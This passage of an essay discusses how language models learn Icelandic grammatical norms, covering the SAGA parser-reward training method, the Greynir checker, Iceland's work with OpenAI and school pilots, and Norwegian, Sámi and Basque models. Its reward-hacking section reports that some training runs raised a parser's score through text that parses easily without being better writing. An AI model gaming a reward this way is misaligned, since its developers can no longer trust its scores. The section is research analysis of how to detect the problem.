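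Other differences matter much less. If two continuations both parse completely and have equally varied vocabulary, the pair is usable only if their values of *s̄* differ by at least 0.375. If only one sentence of a two-sentence continuation parses, its reward falls from 0.87 to 0.73, and this drop of 0.14 is just short of the required difference. So in a one-sentence text, whether the sentence parses matters far more than how well it parses.

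### What changed in the model's Icelandic

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues compared SAGA with three other methods that started from the same model. The table shows the percentage of continuations in which each parser found at least one valid sentence.

| Version of the model | Greynir | Independent parser |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| DPO with ready-made pairs | 59.7 | 76.5 |
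| GRPO | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| sDPO | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| SAGA, one round | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| SAGA, two rounds | 85.4 | 72.0 |

The rise from 70.4 to 88.7 percent is hard to interpret because the training rewarded output that Greynir accepted. The score from Stanza, the parser that played no part in the reward, rose by much less, 4.5 points. With 400 test prompts, that rise could be partly luck, although the average over three runs was similar, at 3.3 points. Stanza was also not entirely independent, because the team had used its results to choose the training settings.

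Stanza is an odd choice for judging modern Icelandic in any case, because it was trained on IcePaHC, a collection of mostly historical texts. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues date the texts from the 10th to the 18th century, while *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues, 2020) dates them from the 12th to the 21st. The training texts listed in Universal Dependencies' *UD Icelandic IcePaHC* begin with a book of homilies dated 1150, probably the same book in which *langa* takes a nominative subject.

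The test that Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues applied to Stanza's output was also loose. A sentence passed if it had a single main verb, a subject and at least five words. They admit that the Danish and Norwegian parsers, which they used with the same test, often give a sentence with an agreement error the same structure as the correct version. Stanza probably does too. Stanza's results are therefore evidence that the trained model writes more complete clauses, but they provide very little evidence about its case endings.

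Three native speakers compared each of 43 pairs of continuations without knowing which came from the trained model. They preferred the trained model's continuation 83 times and the original model's 21 times, with 25 ties, so SAGA won 80 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. The trained model's continuations were longer on average, but they still won 77 percent of the time when they weren't the longer of the pair.

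However, the speakers' ratings on a five-point scale rose by only 0.01 for grammar, compared with 0.51 for fluency. Perhaps people experience better grammar as smoother reading rather than as grammar. Or perhaps most of the improvement was in something else, such as less repetition, which the reward also encouraged. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues accept that their evidence for better Icelandic grammar comes from the parsers.

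Some of the corrections fix clear mistakes. In a sentence about going for coffee and a chat, the original model used the singular verb *spjallaði* ("chatted") with the plural subject *við* ("we"). The trained model wrote about getting coffee before leaving for the airport, and all its verbs agreed with their subjects. Correcting this mistake, like correcting GPT-4's "fresh clean wind", does not require choosing between usage and the standard.

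In Norwegian, parse success rose even more, from 66.5 to 94.5 percent, yet speakers showed no preference, choosing the new text 112 times and the old one 102 times. The speakers judged text from a different, larger model whose grammar was already good, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, we cannot assume that people will prefer text that parses more successfully.

The Icelandic training also had a cost. On a reading test, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5 to 14.3 percent.

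### Reward hacking

A model trained to maximize an automatic score can raise the score without writing any better, which researchers call reward hacking. If the score comes from a parser, the obvious way to do this is to write short, simple or repetitive sentences that always parse.

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues looked for three warning signs: a large gap between the two parsers' scores, less varied vocabulary, and repeated four-word sequences. They had to change the first check for Icelandic because Stanza was trained mostly on old texts, which made the gap large even before the language model was trained. Instead, they flagged a model if its Greynir score rose while its Stanza score fell below its starting point.

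By this rule, GRPO and sDPO both hacked the reward. In both methods, the model generates new text that is scored at every training step, so it has many chances to learn what the parser accepts. The evidence is fairly strong for sDPO, since Greynir's approval rate rose by 12.3 points while Stanza's fell by 4. GRPO failed the test by only one point, or four prompts out of 400. DPO with ready-made pairs of correct and deliberately damaged sentences did not hack the reward, but it lowered Greynir's approval rate.

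SAGA's second round of training also counts as hacking under this rule. After it, the model's Greynir score was still 15 points above the original model's, but its Stanza score was almost 4 points below. The team therefore limited training to one round, but did not flag the second as hacking. It did flag another SAGA run, which used Microsoft's Phi-4 instead of GPT-SW3 and had an unusually large gap between the two parsers' scores.

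The Danish experiments show why the formula includes a vocabulary term. Without it, 98.5 percent of the Danish continuations still parsed, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary Danish sentences, with its perplexity rising from 19.8 to 32.5 (lower is better).

Hacking could also affect a disputed form without either parser detecting it. A model penalised for *mér langar* might learn to write *mig langar*, as intended, or it might learn to avoid the verb and write *ég vil kaffi*, a blunter way to say "I want coffee". Its grammar would then be correct, but it would have lost one of the most common ways of expressing a wish in Icelandic.

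### Whether Greynir accepts *mér langar*

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence in which Greynir rejects the nominative *ég* and accepts the accusative *mig*. They don't test the dative *mér*. If Greynir rejects it as well, SAGA enforces the standard against a form that most Icelanders accept. Greynir's published descriptions don't show whether it rejects *mér*.

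Þorsteinsson, Óladóttir and Loftsson describe how they wrote the rules of the Greynir parser in *A Wide-Coverage Context-Free Grammar for Icelandic and an Accompanying Parsing System* (2019). They started with a small grammar for basic sentences, ran it on news articles and added rules to fill the largest gaps that the failures revealed. After two or three person-years, Greynir could parse about 90 percent of 8.7 million sentences from news sites. Its grammar largely describes edited news, the same kind of text that dominates the corpora.

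The team later added rules for common mistakes, so that the parser can analyse a nonstandard sentence and label the mistake instead of failing. Óladóttir and colleagues mention dative substitution as an example of a structure with its own error rule. They write that ordinary parsing leaves these rules out, "except for a few very common error rules". They don't list the exceptions, but dative substitution is certainly common enough to be one.

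Suppose it is not an exception. If the untrained model writes *mér* three times in ten, about five of its 16 continuations will contain *mér langaði* and score −1. If the other eleven score 0.87, two standard deviations below the average is about −1.4, so the rejected answer will be one with *mér*. Every usable pair from such a prompt would push the model towards *mig*. No prompt would come from a sentence with *mér langar* either, because the team kept only sentences that Greynir could parse.

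If dative substitution is an exception, *mér langaði* parses and the two versions get nearly the same reward. Greynir might deduct points for the dative, but the pair would become usable only if the parse score fell from 50 to about −30. Without a usable pair, SAGA would leave the model's choice of pronoun roughly as the original training text had set it.

A single rule in a grammar file could therefore determine which norm the model learns. Greynir is open source, so developers can and should test whether it accepts both versions of the coffee sentence before they train anything. If it rejects one, a developer who wants to permit both could add the missing rule, which is easier than changing the habits of forty volunteers.

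Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues note in general terms that parsers encode the standard written language and may penalise dialects and older usage. They argue that an imperfect parser is still good enough, since it only has to rank the better text first more often than not. In a sample of 300 correct sentences, Greynir failed on 11.7 percent, mostly verbless fragments from parliamentary records. Their argument works for random mistakes, which largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but not for a rule against the dative, which would push the model in the same direction every time.

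### The checker as a judge

A developer could also use the checker, GreynirCorrect, to score a model's text. Its documentation shows that it treats the dative as an error. An early version of *A spelling and grammar corrector for Icelandic* gives the example *Páli, vini mínum, langaði að horfa á sjónvarpið*, "My friend Páll wanted to watch television". The checker's message is that the subject of *langa* should be in the accusative, not the dative.

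Later versions are milder. In a newer edition of *A spelling and grammar corrector for Icelandic*, the message is that the phrase should "probably" be *Pál, vin minn*, and the corrected sentence keeps the dative. *Yfirlestur.is*, Miðeind's documentation for the checker's website, gives the example *Mér dreimdi stórann brauðhleyf*, "I dreamt of a big loaf of bread". The checker corrects the three misspellings and leaves *mér* unchanged, but adds a note that it should probably be *mig*. Miðeind explains that the system deliberately applies grammar corrections less aggressively than spelling corrections.

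The same program could therefore support either norm. A developer who ran training text through the automatic correction would standardize the spelling but keep every *mér*. If the developer instead deducted points for each note, the model would learn to write *mig*.

Óladóttir and colleagues took the checker's rules from the language council's spelling rules and from Málfarsbankinn, an online collection of advice on usage. Proofreaders had used both to mark up the error corpus that guided the checker's development. The team acknowledges that speakers disagree about dative substitution and the new passive, and that the checker follows the prescriptive side. Taking that side is reasonable in a tool for people who want to know what a strict reader would object to and can ignore its suggestions. If a developer turned those suggestions into a reward, training would push the model to follow them,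 although nobody in Iceland is required to follow most of the advice.

The checker would not be a very thorough judge. In the 2022 tests it found only one of the four case errors in the sample, though it did not flag any correct case forms as errors. Four errors are too few to support a firm conclusion, and later releases such as Miðeind's *GreynirCorrect 4.1.2* (2025) may do better.

### Instructions, word lists and switches

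Retraining is not always worth the trouble, even though a round of SAGA takes only two to four hours on one graphics processor. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also don't let schools or ministries retrain their models freely. A school can still write instructions, supply word lists and check the output.

Models may be able to follow instructions about linguistic norms without doing so reliably, and a small experiment in *SAGA* gives reason for caution. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues gave two chat models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 25 pairs of Icelandic continuations and asked which was better. Claude preferred the trained model's text 19 times and the original model's 4 times, while Gemini was almost evenly split, at 13 to 11. The two models clearly applied different standards despite the identical wording, although the experiment tested judging rather than writing,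 and each model judged each pair only once.

The wording would have been little help with *mér langar*, because the models had to check both for correct case and for "naturalness as a native Icelandic speaker would write". For this verb, the first criterion favors *mig*, while the second also allows *mér*. An instruction to write *mig* with *langa*, even in informal messages, would be clearer. But the Icelandic Error Corpus sorts proofreaders' corrections into 258 types, and an instruction that covered them all would be as long as a short grammar book.

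Instructions can also change the norm a model applies to other people's writing, as they did in the Dutch study of street language. This does not mean that the same models would then write convincing street language.

Lists suit vocabulary better than grammar, since a word is either on the list or not. Miðeind accepts glossaries for its translation service and also lets users of its checker list words that it should not flag. Such a list can protect loanwords. When a word is not in its dictionary, the checker looks for known words that differ by one letter and may suggest one that fits the context. If the dictionary lacked *læka*, the loan verb for clicking "like" on Facebook, the candidates would include *líka*, the native verb that Icelanders declined to use for the button.

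Users can also switch off individual rules. A games company that wanted its characters to talk like teenagers could turn off the rule about dative subjects, while a law firm using the same model could leave it on. The switch is rather crude, because the documentation shows the same error code for the verbs *langa*, *vanta* and *dreyma*. Somebody who accepts *mér langar* but not *mér dreymdi* would have to sort the notes by verb.

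A chatbot could offer its users a similar choice, for example between a formal letter and a message to a friend, and adjust both its instructions and its checker to match. This would follow the language council's advice to fit one's style to the occasion. But switching off a rule only stops the checker from flagging *mér*. If training has already made that form very improbable, the instructions alone would have to get the model to produce it, and the message to a friend may still sound like the formal letter.

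## Government partnerships and national models

Schools and ministries can't retrain ChatGPT, but some governments have tried to influence how models are trained, either by giving a foreign company text and volunteers or by paying for their own model. We can compare these attempts by who chose the text, who rated the output, which norm the raters' instructions specified, and who can change the model later. Iceland has relied mostly on foreign companies, while universities and a library in Norway and the Basque Country have built models. A group of Sámi language technologists objects to generated text altogether.

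### Iceland's language technology programmes

In 2014 Alþingi unanimously passed a resolution on the position of Icelandic in the digital age. The state then funded a language technology programme from 2019 to 2023, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), a paper by the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the company Miðeind and the private non-profit language technology centre Almannarómur. The ministry funded core projects in full, and companies that built products with Icelandic language technology could get back half of their development costs.

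The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) describes how the first programme worked. Almannarómur managed it for the ministry, and SÍM, a consortium of universities, institutions, companies and associations, did the research and development. Three foreign experts reviewed SÍM's progress reports before any money was paid out. They advised on technical matters, and nobody in this arrangement had the job of deciding whose Icelandic the text collections should represent.

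Anyone may use the results free of charge, including in commercial products, under open licences such as CC BY. The ministry wanted Icelandic to appear in as many products as possible, and charging Google or OpenAI for the text would have worked against that. However, the state also gave up a chance to set conditions. Under CC BY, companies must credit the source, but the ministry can't tell them how their models should write.

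Novelists were harder to persuade than the compilers of news archives. They feared losing sales and didn't want models to imitate them. Under a compromise between the Writers' Union and the programme, the corpus compilers cut manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them and normally leave out the author's name. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from 500 words, so shuffling the fragments does little to hinder that learning. Novels should also add some variety to a collection dominated by edited news, since they contain dialogue, and some characters presumably say the nonstandard *mér langar*.

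The ministry advises other small countries to clean their own web text, because foreign developers don't know the language well enough to do it. The advice is sensible, and following it also gives a country some influence over norms, since whoever writes the filter for Icelandic, for example, decides what counts as bad Icelandic before OpenAI or anyone else sees the text.

For 2024–2026, a three-person steering group proposed spending at least 285 million krónur a year, roughly two million US dollars. That included 100 million for core projects, 60 million for grants to put the technology to use, 40 million for maintenance and 85 million for management and promotion. The group had consulted representatives of twelve companies, universities, ministries and other organizations, who disagreed about whether Iceland should keep building its own tools from scratch. Some thought adapting foreign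 technology could be cheaper and more effective. The plan is closer to the second view, with much of its emphasis on getting people to use what already exists and on relations with foreign companies.

The steering group also noticed that the expertise from the first programme had stayed in the universities and companies that did the work. If the ministry wanted to change how an Icelandic grammar checker treats *mér langar*, it would have to find someone outside the government who understood the code. The group recommended an institute for AI and language technology, partly to give the country an institutional memory. The group looked at Denmark's Alexandra Institute, which gets about a third of its money from the Danish state, a third from the EU and a third from industry, and at AI Sweden, which gets half its money from a state agency and half from around 120 companies and universities.

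In July 2025 the government published an action plan, Menningar-, nýsköpunar- og háskólaráðuneytið's *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind 2025-2027* (2025), which covers areas from AI in the ministries to health data. It provides for a central institution of this kind and stresses using Icelandic data to develop language models and domestic software.

### The work with OpenAI

In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to several large American technology companies and offered to help them add Icelandic to their products. The most successful of these meetings led to the work on GPT-4. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who ran Almannarómur at the time, told OpenAI that Icelandic had to get into the applications people use every day, because gathering data and building software in Iceland was not enough.

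OpenAI's account of the forty volunteers who corrected GPT-4's answers doesn't explain how Miðeind picked them or include the instructions they worked from. It does hint at how OpenAI understood Icelandic norms, since it says that Iceland coins terms for new ideas "rather than adopting so-called 'loanwords'". This purist description is stricter than the language council's policy, which accepts loanwords that adapt to Icelandic grammar. A volunteer who took it as guidance would have changed *bíll*, the everyday word for "car", to *bifreið*. There is no evidence that any of them did, and as Icelanders they would have known not to use *bifreið* in a friendly message.

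In the second part of the collaboration, OpenAI received far more text. By September 2024 it had over 4 billion words of Icelandic, along with benchmarks for measuring progress, according to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. The company used text from this supply in GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and in the models that followed. The ministry doesn't say that these models also used the volunteers' ratings, which may have affected only GPT-4, a model OpenAI has long since replaced.

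People in Iceland chose which text to offer, and OpenAI chose how much weight to give it. The weighting matters a lot because it changes how often *mig* and *mér* appear in training. A company can train a model on the same newspaper archive once or several times, or mix the archive with Icelandic pages from its own web crawl.

Miðeind's experiments also showed OpenAI that its models handled rare letters poorly and split Icelandic into too many tokens, which made the models slower and more expensive to run in Icelandic. The ministry credits the resulting exchange with helping to improve support for many languages in later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

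The benchmarks may have had even more influence, since the ministry says they guided OpenAI's developers. Their quality therefore matters too. The ministry suggests that other countries could machine-translate some tests, such as ARC and MMLU, with human correction where necessary. But Ingimundarson and colleagues found that machine translation ruined most of the Icelandic MMLU, and a country that provides a test like that gives the developer a poor idea of its language.

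It is hard to tell how much the partnership improved the Icelandic of OpenAI's models. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs reports great progress in grammar and especially in understanding Icelandic and translating it into English, and takes this as proof that such investment is worthwhile. But GPT-4 Turbo and its successors differed from GPT-4 in many other ways. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4o on Ármannsson and colleagues' grammar benchmark, even though Iceland's partnership was with OpenAI. Claude may just have been the better model, or Anthropic may have downloaded the same open corpora, in which case the licences did more for Icelandic than the partnership did.

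The ministry notes that a model might answer the question of who discovered America with Leifur Eiríksson in Icelandic and Christopher Columbus in English, but it warns that the language of a question isn't always a good guide to the asker's culture. Icelandic adjectives have different forms for men and women, and the ministry objects that models have been more likely to choose the feminine form for some negative traits. On other points of grammar, its stated aim is "grammatically correct output", which it does not define.

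The ministry was also preparing a campaign in which the public would help identify toxic speech and bias in Icelandic text. It wrote that such decisions "should ideally not be left up to tech companies alone." The same method would work for grammar. Anyone who can judge whether a comment is abusive can also say whether *mér langar* belongs in a text message, and a developer would learn more about usage from thousands of judgements from across the country than from forty volunteers.

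### Claude and Gemini in Icelandic schools

In November 2025 Anthropic and the Icelandic education ministry announced a pilot to give hundreds of teachers access to Claude for planning lessons, preparing classroom materials and handling paperwork. The education minister, Guðmundur Ingi Kristinsson, said the government wanted to explore what AI could do for education while keeping possible harm in mind (Min, 2025, *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*). Anthropic called the project one of the world's first comprehensive national pilots of AI in education.

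ETUCE, the joint committee of the European teachers' unions, thought this description misleading. Its *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* pointed out that the project was to last six months, from October 2025 to April 2026, and involve about 7 percent of primary and secondary teachers. About 260 teachers in upper secondary and vocational schools got Claude, and about 300 in primary and lower secondary schools got Google's Gemini. Iceland's Directorate of Education and School Services led the pilot with the Icelandic Teachers' Union, according to the directorate's *AI Pilot Project*. Google's *Transforming Nordic classrooms through responsible AI partnerships* adds that the Gemini group also got NotebookLM, a tool for working with one's own documents.

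Unlike the GPT-4 project, this was a trial of finished products, for which Anthropic and Google had already chosen the training text and the raters. Teachers could use the tools as much or as little as they liked and only had to answer a short survey every few weeks. ETUCE describes lively discussions among the upper secondary teachers about teaching methods, ethics and privacy, but doesn't mention the quality of the tools' Icelandic or a norm for it.

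Teachers are still well placed to control what reaches their pupils. A teacher who asks Claude for a worksheet reads it before handing it out and can change *mér* to *mig*, or leave it. Teachers have enforced the Icelandic standard since the 19th century, and they kept that role here. Their role would shrink if pupils used Claude themselves, or if teachers got used to its Icelandic and stopped correcting it.

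The surveys could also have produced useful evidence at almost no cost. If the directorate had asked 560 teachers to save every sentence they corrected, it would have had a large collection of current models' mistakes and a record of which forms teachers correct even though most of their pupils use them. A future pilot could still do this.

The directorate's power came from being a possible customer. ETUCE quotes it as saying that the pilot should come before any decision on whether and how schools will use such tools. Iceland cannot retrain Claude, but it could ask Anthropic for specific improvements before signing a larger contract, much as a Norwegian hospital can insist on a model that handles both written standards.

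### The argument over an Icelandic state model

Iceland's reliance on foreign AI companies became a public dispute in 2026, partly in opinion articles on the news site Vísir. Logi Einarsson, the minister for culture, innovation and universities, called AI sovereignty the modern struggle for independence in the title of his article of 25 March. He defined it as a nation's capacity to develop, host and influence AI technology. In June, Arnþórsson (2026) called public data a national resource in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* and said that the state must create its own language model. A month later, Hafsteinn Einarsson (2026) published *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* ("We don't need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad").

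The minister's definition combines developing, hosting and influencing a model. A country can do each of these separately, and each gives it a different kind of control over linguistic norms. A country that develops a model can choose the training text and the raters. A country that hosts a model runs it on computers it controls. Iceland could host a model trained by someone else, and no foreign company could then replace it with a version that wrote worse Icelandic. Iceland already has influence with OpenAI, but only for as long as OpenAI is willing to listen.

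Arnþórsson compares data to a natural resource, an appealing comparison in a country that lives largely off its fishing grounds. Unlike fish, text isn't used up, so the state can give the same corpus to OpenAI, Anthropic and its own model builders. The comparison works better for bargaining, since Iceland could attach conditions to text it hasn't released yet, though it can't take back text already released under an open licence. It is unclear whether a foreign company would accept such conditions for the sake of a few hundred thousand speakers.

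The title of Hafsteinn Einarsson's article allows for more options than Arnþórsson's. If Iceland does not need to buy sovereignty from abroad, it might get it from a state model or from Icelandic universities and companies working with openly available models. Miðeind and the University of Iceland have some experience of this, having won a large EU grant in 2023 to help develop a model for the Germanic languages, including Icelandic.

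*New IIIM Report* (Thórisson, 2026) presents an Icelandic AI institute's report, which argues that present-day AI threatens democracy, freedom and the sovereignty of the Nordic countries, and that nations with little data should look for an alternative. On that view, an Icelandic copy of ChatGPT would still be the wrong kind of AI. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) considers sovereignty over-emphasised, because leadership in AI depends on expertise and business networks that take years to build. It advises countries to specialise.

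Thórisson is right that small languages suffer from a method that needs so much text, but nobody can choose a default for a system that doesn't exist yet. The World Economic Forum's point is more pressing. A state model from a country of Iceland's size would probably be much less capable than the best American ones. For the choice between *mig* and *mér*, though, Iceland needs only a competent model that it can adjust, and such models are free.

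In October 2026, an expert group appointed by Iceland's government presented 69 proposals in ten policy areas (All Things Nordic, *Iceland's AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre*, 2026). They cover schools, language technology, data, copyright and the use of AI in public services (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Makes 69 Recommendations*, 2026). Several of these bear on linguistic norms even without mentioning grammar. Copyright rules, for example, help determine whether a model learns Icelandic from novels and newspapers or from online posts.

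### Norway's models and their two standards

Norway's National Library receives a copy of what Norwegian publishers put out and has digitised books and newspapers on a very large scale, which gives it a collection of text that few small countries can match. In *Operationalizing a National Digital Library* (2021), Kummervold and colleagues at the library used this collection to train a model that analyses Norwegian text. The model did better than a multilingual model from Google on several tasks in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, although some of the scanned text was full of recognition errors. The government has since asked the library to train Norwegian language models and make them available.

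Here librarians chose the text, under a national legal deposit law and in negotiation with rights holders. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted works. Books and newspapers generally improved the models' test scores, while fiction seemed to lower them. A developer who looked only at these scores might leave out fiction, and with it much of the written dialogue, but the tests didn't measure whether the model could still write a natural conversation.

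The University of Oslo has since built text-generating models. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) present one, NorMistral-11B, in *Small Languages, Big Models*. They started from a model by the French company Mistral, gave it a new token vocabulary and trained it further on Bokmål, Nynorsk and Northern Sámi. It is a base model with no preference training, so raters have not influenced whether it writes *boken* or *boka*.

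Norwegian developers can name the official rules as their norm and test a model in both written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. NorEval, a collection of 24 datasets that Mikhailov and colleagues published in 2025, covers both. Testing each standard separately shows whether a model writes good Bokmål but poor Nynorsk, a difference that an average score would not show.

The two standards create a problem that Iceland doesn't have. "I want coffee" is *jeg vil ha kaffe* in Bokmål and can be *eg vil ha kaffi* in Nynorsk. A model that always picked the more common version would never write Nynorsk, since Bokmål is much more widely used. A developer who wants to treat the standards equally has to give Nynorsk more weight in training than its share of the text, or have the model follow the standard the user writes in. Each standard also has optional forms, and treating the standards equally doesn't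 determine which of those forms the model should use. Newspapers and publishers have traditionally favoured more conservative forms of Bokmål, so a model trained on a library's collection probably writes *boken* more often than many Norwegians do.

Anyone can download NorMistral-11B and train it further. A county that preferred *boka* could make its own version without permission from Oslo or Mistral.

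### The Sámi objection to generated text

Northern Sámi has roughly 20,000 speakers in Norway, Sweden and Finland. A group at the University of Tromsø has made keyboards, spelling checkers and grammar checkers for it and other Sámi languages for many years. In *The Ethical Question* (2024), group members Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues criticise the usual way of building language models.

Their objection starts with the training text. Developers of English models can collect everything on the web and get good results. Sámi text on the web is a poor guide to the current written norm, partly because many speakers had little or no schooling in their own language and the spelling rules have changed. A model trained on it would learn outdated spellings and common mistakes. The people who build the model usually can't read Sámi, so they don't notice errors in the training text or the output.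 Wiechetek and colleagues also complain that developers ignore copyright, and that text from language models is already filling the web.

That last point is more serious for Sámi than for larger languages. So few people write Northern Sámi that a single website of machine-translated articles could publish more text in a week than Northern Sámi journalists do in a year. The next model would learn from the last one's output, and so would students who took the articles for real Sámi.

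Tools with handwritten rules avoid this. A linguist who knows the language enters its words and the rules for inflecting them. The speaker writes the text, and the checker compares it with these words and rules. If the body that sets the written norm changes a spelling, the linguist changes an entry. All four questions then have clear answers. Nobody needs to collect a huge amount of text or rate output, anybody can inspect the norm in the rules, and people in the language community can change it the same afternoon.

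But a checker can't draft a letter, summarise a contract or answer a pupil's question about photosynthesis. A Sámi speaker who wants that help will ask for it in Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish. In the terms Kristján Árnason used for Icelandic, the rule-based tools preserve the form of the language well but leave a growing domain to larger neighbouring languages. The group's refusal doesn't stop others from using Sámi text, either. The Oslo model already includes Northern Sámi, and foreign companies can train on whatever Sámi text they find online.

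Still, Wiechetek and colleagues raise the possibility, missing from the Icelandic debate, that a bad model is worse than none. Whether it is depends on how many people write the language and how good the models are. Icelandic has far more text and much better models than Northern Sámi, so the argument is weaker for Icelandic. It would be stronger for a smaller language such as Faroese.

### Latxa and unified Basque

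Basque has around 800,000 speakers. Its dialects differ much more than those of Icelandic, and until the late 1960s it had no common written form. Euskaltzaindia, the Basque language academy, then began to create one, called *euskara batua* ("unified Basque"). Schools, newspapers and the government now use it. "I want coffee" is *kafea nahi dut* in unified Basque, while many people in the west say *kafea gura dot*.

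Researchers at the University of the Basque Country, with support from the Basque government, built a family of models called Latxa (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024). They took Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on 4.3 million Basque documents, or 4.2 billion tokens, from news sites, a newspaper archive, books, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. Basque writers mostly use the unified standard in such texts, so the models learned it without anybody having to prescribe it.

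The team's tests also favoured unified Basque, the standard form. One has 5,169 questions from past examinations for an official certificate in advanced Basque. Others came from reading tests, trivia and examinations for public-sector jobs. The largest Latxa model did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the language examination, but worse on reading comprehension and on questions that required more knowledge. Because people wrote the questions for Basque candidates, they avoid the translation errors that spoiled some of the Icelandic tests. But a candidate or model that answered in western dialect would fail the language examination, so it measures how well Latxa handles unified Basque and can't show whether it could write in the dialect people speak in Biscay.

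A later study, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of turning such a model into a chatbot and collected preferences from 1,680 ordinary speakers. The best version, built on a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, came close to much larger commercial models in Basque.

Unlike the forty Icelanders, who produced examples for training a model, these participants compared finished models. The team had the original Llama model generate the instructions and answers for training, so the Basque came from the collected texts and no raters had to choose between *nahi dut* and *gura dot*. This method is cheap and avoids imposing a few people's taste, but it also means that nobody deliberately decided how to handle the dialects.

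Latxa follows the Basque academy's standard because educated Basques write that way. The academy did most of its work decades before Latxa was built, and a developer who wants to know whether a form is standard can look it up. Icelandic developers could copy the rest of the Basque method within a year or so, but they could not produce a documented standard that educated people already use in that time.

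### Supplying text or owning a model

The Icelandic, Norwegian and Basque experiences allow a rough comparison of what a government gets in each case.

| | Giving text and tests to a foreign company | Owning an adapted open model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The government chooses what to offer, the company how much to use | The government chooses everything after the original training |
| Raters and their instructions | The company decides whether to use them | The government can select the raters and publish the instructions |
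| Updates | The company can change or withdraw the model | The government can keep an old version for as long as it likes |
| Users | Everyone who already uses the company's products | Public services, and anyone else who chooses the model |
| Main cost | Collecting text and writing tests | The same, plus computers, staff and regular replacement |

Reach is the strongest argument for supplying text. Sigurbjörnsdóttir (2026) reported in *ChatGPT trónir á toppnum* that ChatGPT is the most popular model among Icelanders who use AI in Icelandic, and that most people use Google's translation service even though it isn't considered the best. If Icelanders don't switch translators to get better Icelandic, few will switch chatbots over a linguistic norm. A state model with a good policy on *mér langar* would therefore have little effect if everyone kept using ChatGPT.

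A company's good will is less reliable than its reach. OpenAI found Icelandic a useful test case for small languages, but it could lose interest. A company may also unintentionally release a new model that writes worse Icelandic than the old one, as happened with Claude 4, and customers can then only wait or move to a competitor.

Owning a national model gives a government much more control, but not complete control. Latxa is built on Meta's Llama, and NorMistral-11B on a model from the French company Mistral. The Basque and Norwegian teams had no say in the original training, which used little Basque or Norwegian text, and their models may retain English habits from it. If Meta and Mistral stopped publishing their models, both teams could keep the ones they have but would fall further behind each year.

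A government-funded model doesn't necessarily write better. In the Polish school essays, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than PLLuM, though PLLuM's references to Polish culture were better. A ministry that wants fewer errors may well be better off with a foreign model. If it wants to choose between two correct forms, it needs some way to adjust the model.

Adjusting an existing model, as in the SAGA experiment, costs much less than training one from scratch. If the dispute in Iceland were only about grammatical forms, it would not justify the expense of training a new state model. Arnþórsson's case must therefore depend mainly on other concerns, such as control over public data.

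A state-controlled model used in public services would reach everyone who deals with them, however few people chose to use it elsewhere. A citizen who writes to the tax office, for example, can't choose which model drafts the reply. Icelandic law also requires the language in such texts to be careful, simple and clear. If a ministry ran an open model on Icelandic computers and adapted it with the corpora the state has already paid for, it could decide how its letters read, and a company's updates wouldn't change them.

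For the chatbots that people choose themselves, better tests are probably the most useful thing a government can supply. A company is free to use 4 billion words of text however it likes, and a few million more will not make it reconsider its mix of training data. But a developer who sees a score fall before release has a reason to find out why. Iceland could publish a benchmark of letters, text messages and school exercises, with the acceptable forms listed for each. The ministry would then have to specify in which of them a model may write *mér langar*, which no published document about its work with OpenAI does.

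## Whether model output changes the language

If Iceland published a list of situations where a model may write *mér langar*, the list would directly affect only the model's own text. Many people have the larger worry that models will change the language itself. This worry combines three claims: that people copy a model's wording, that machine-written text ends up in the training data of later models, and that people give up their language for English because machines handle English better.

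Copying and feedback could both cause homogenization, the loss of variety in how people write or speak. If every chatbot wrote the standard *mig langar* and everyone copied it, the dative would disappear with this verb. Some Icelandic teachers would welcome that, but few of them would welcome a switch to English. Copying is the best-studied of the three, but nearly all the evidence on it comes from English.

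### Writing with a model's suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants in each country received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In the group with suggestions, the model supplied about 53 percent of the Indians' text and 42 percent of the Americans'.

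The team converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of the essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails to the boss, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not much better than guessing. The Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both effects were small.

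Grammar correction by the model can't fully explain the change in the Indians' essays. Agarwal and colleagues ran a grammar checker on all the essays and found that errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and that the fall among the Indians was not statistically significant. The content changed too. Indians who described the festival of Diwali without suggestions mentioned the goddess Laxmi and the worship of cows, while an essay written with suggestions mentioned family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

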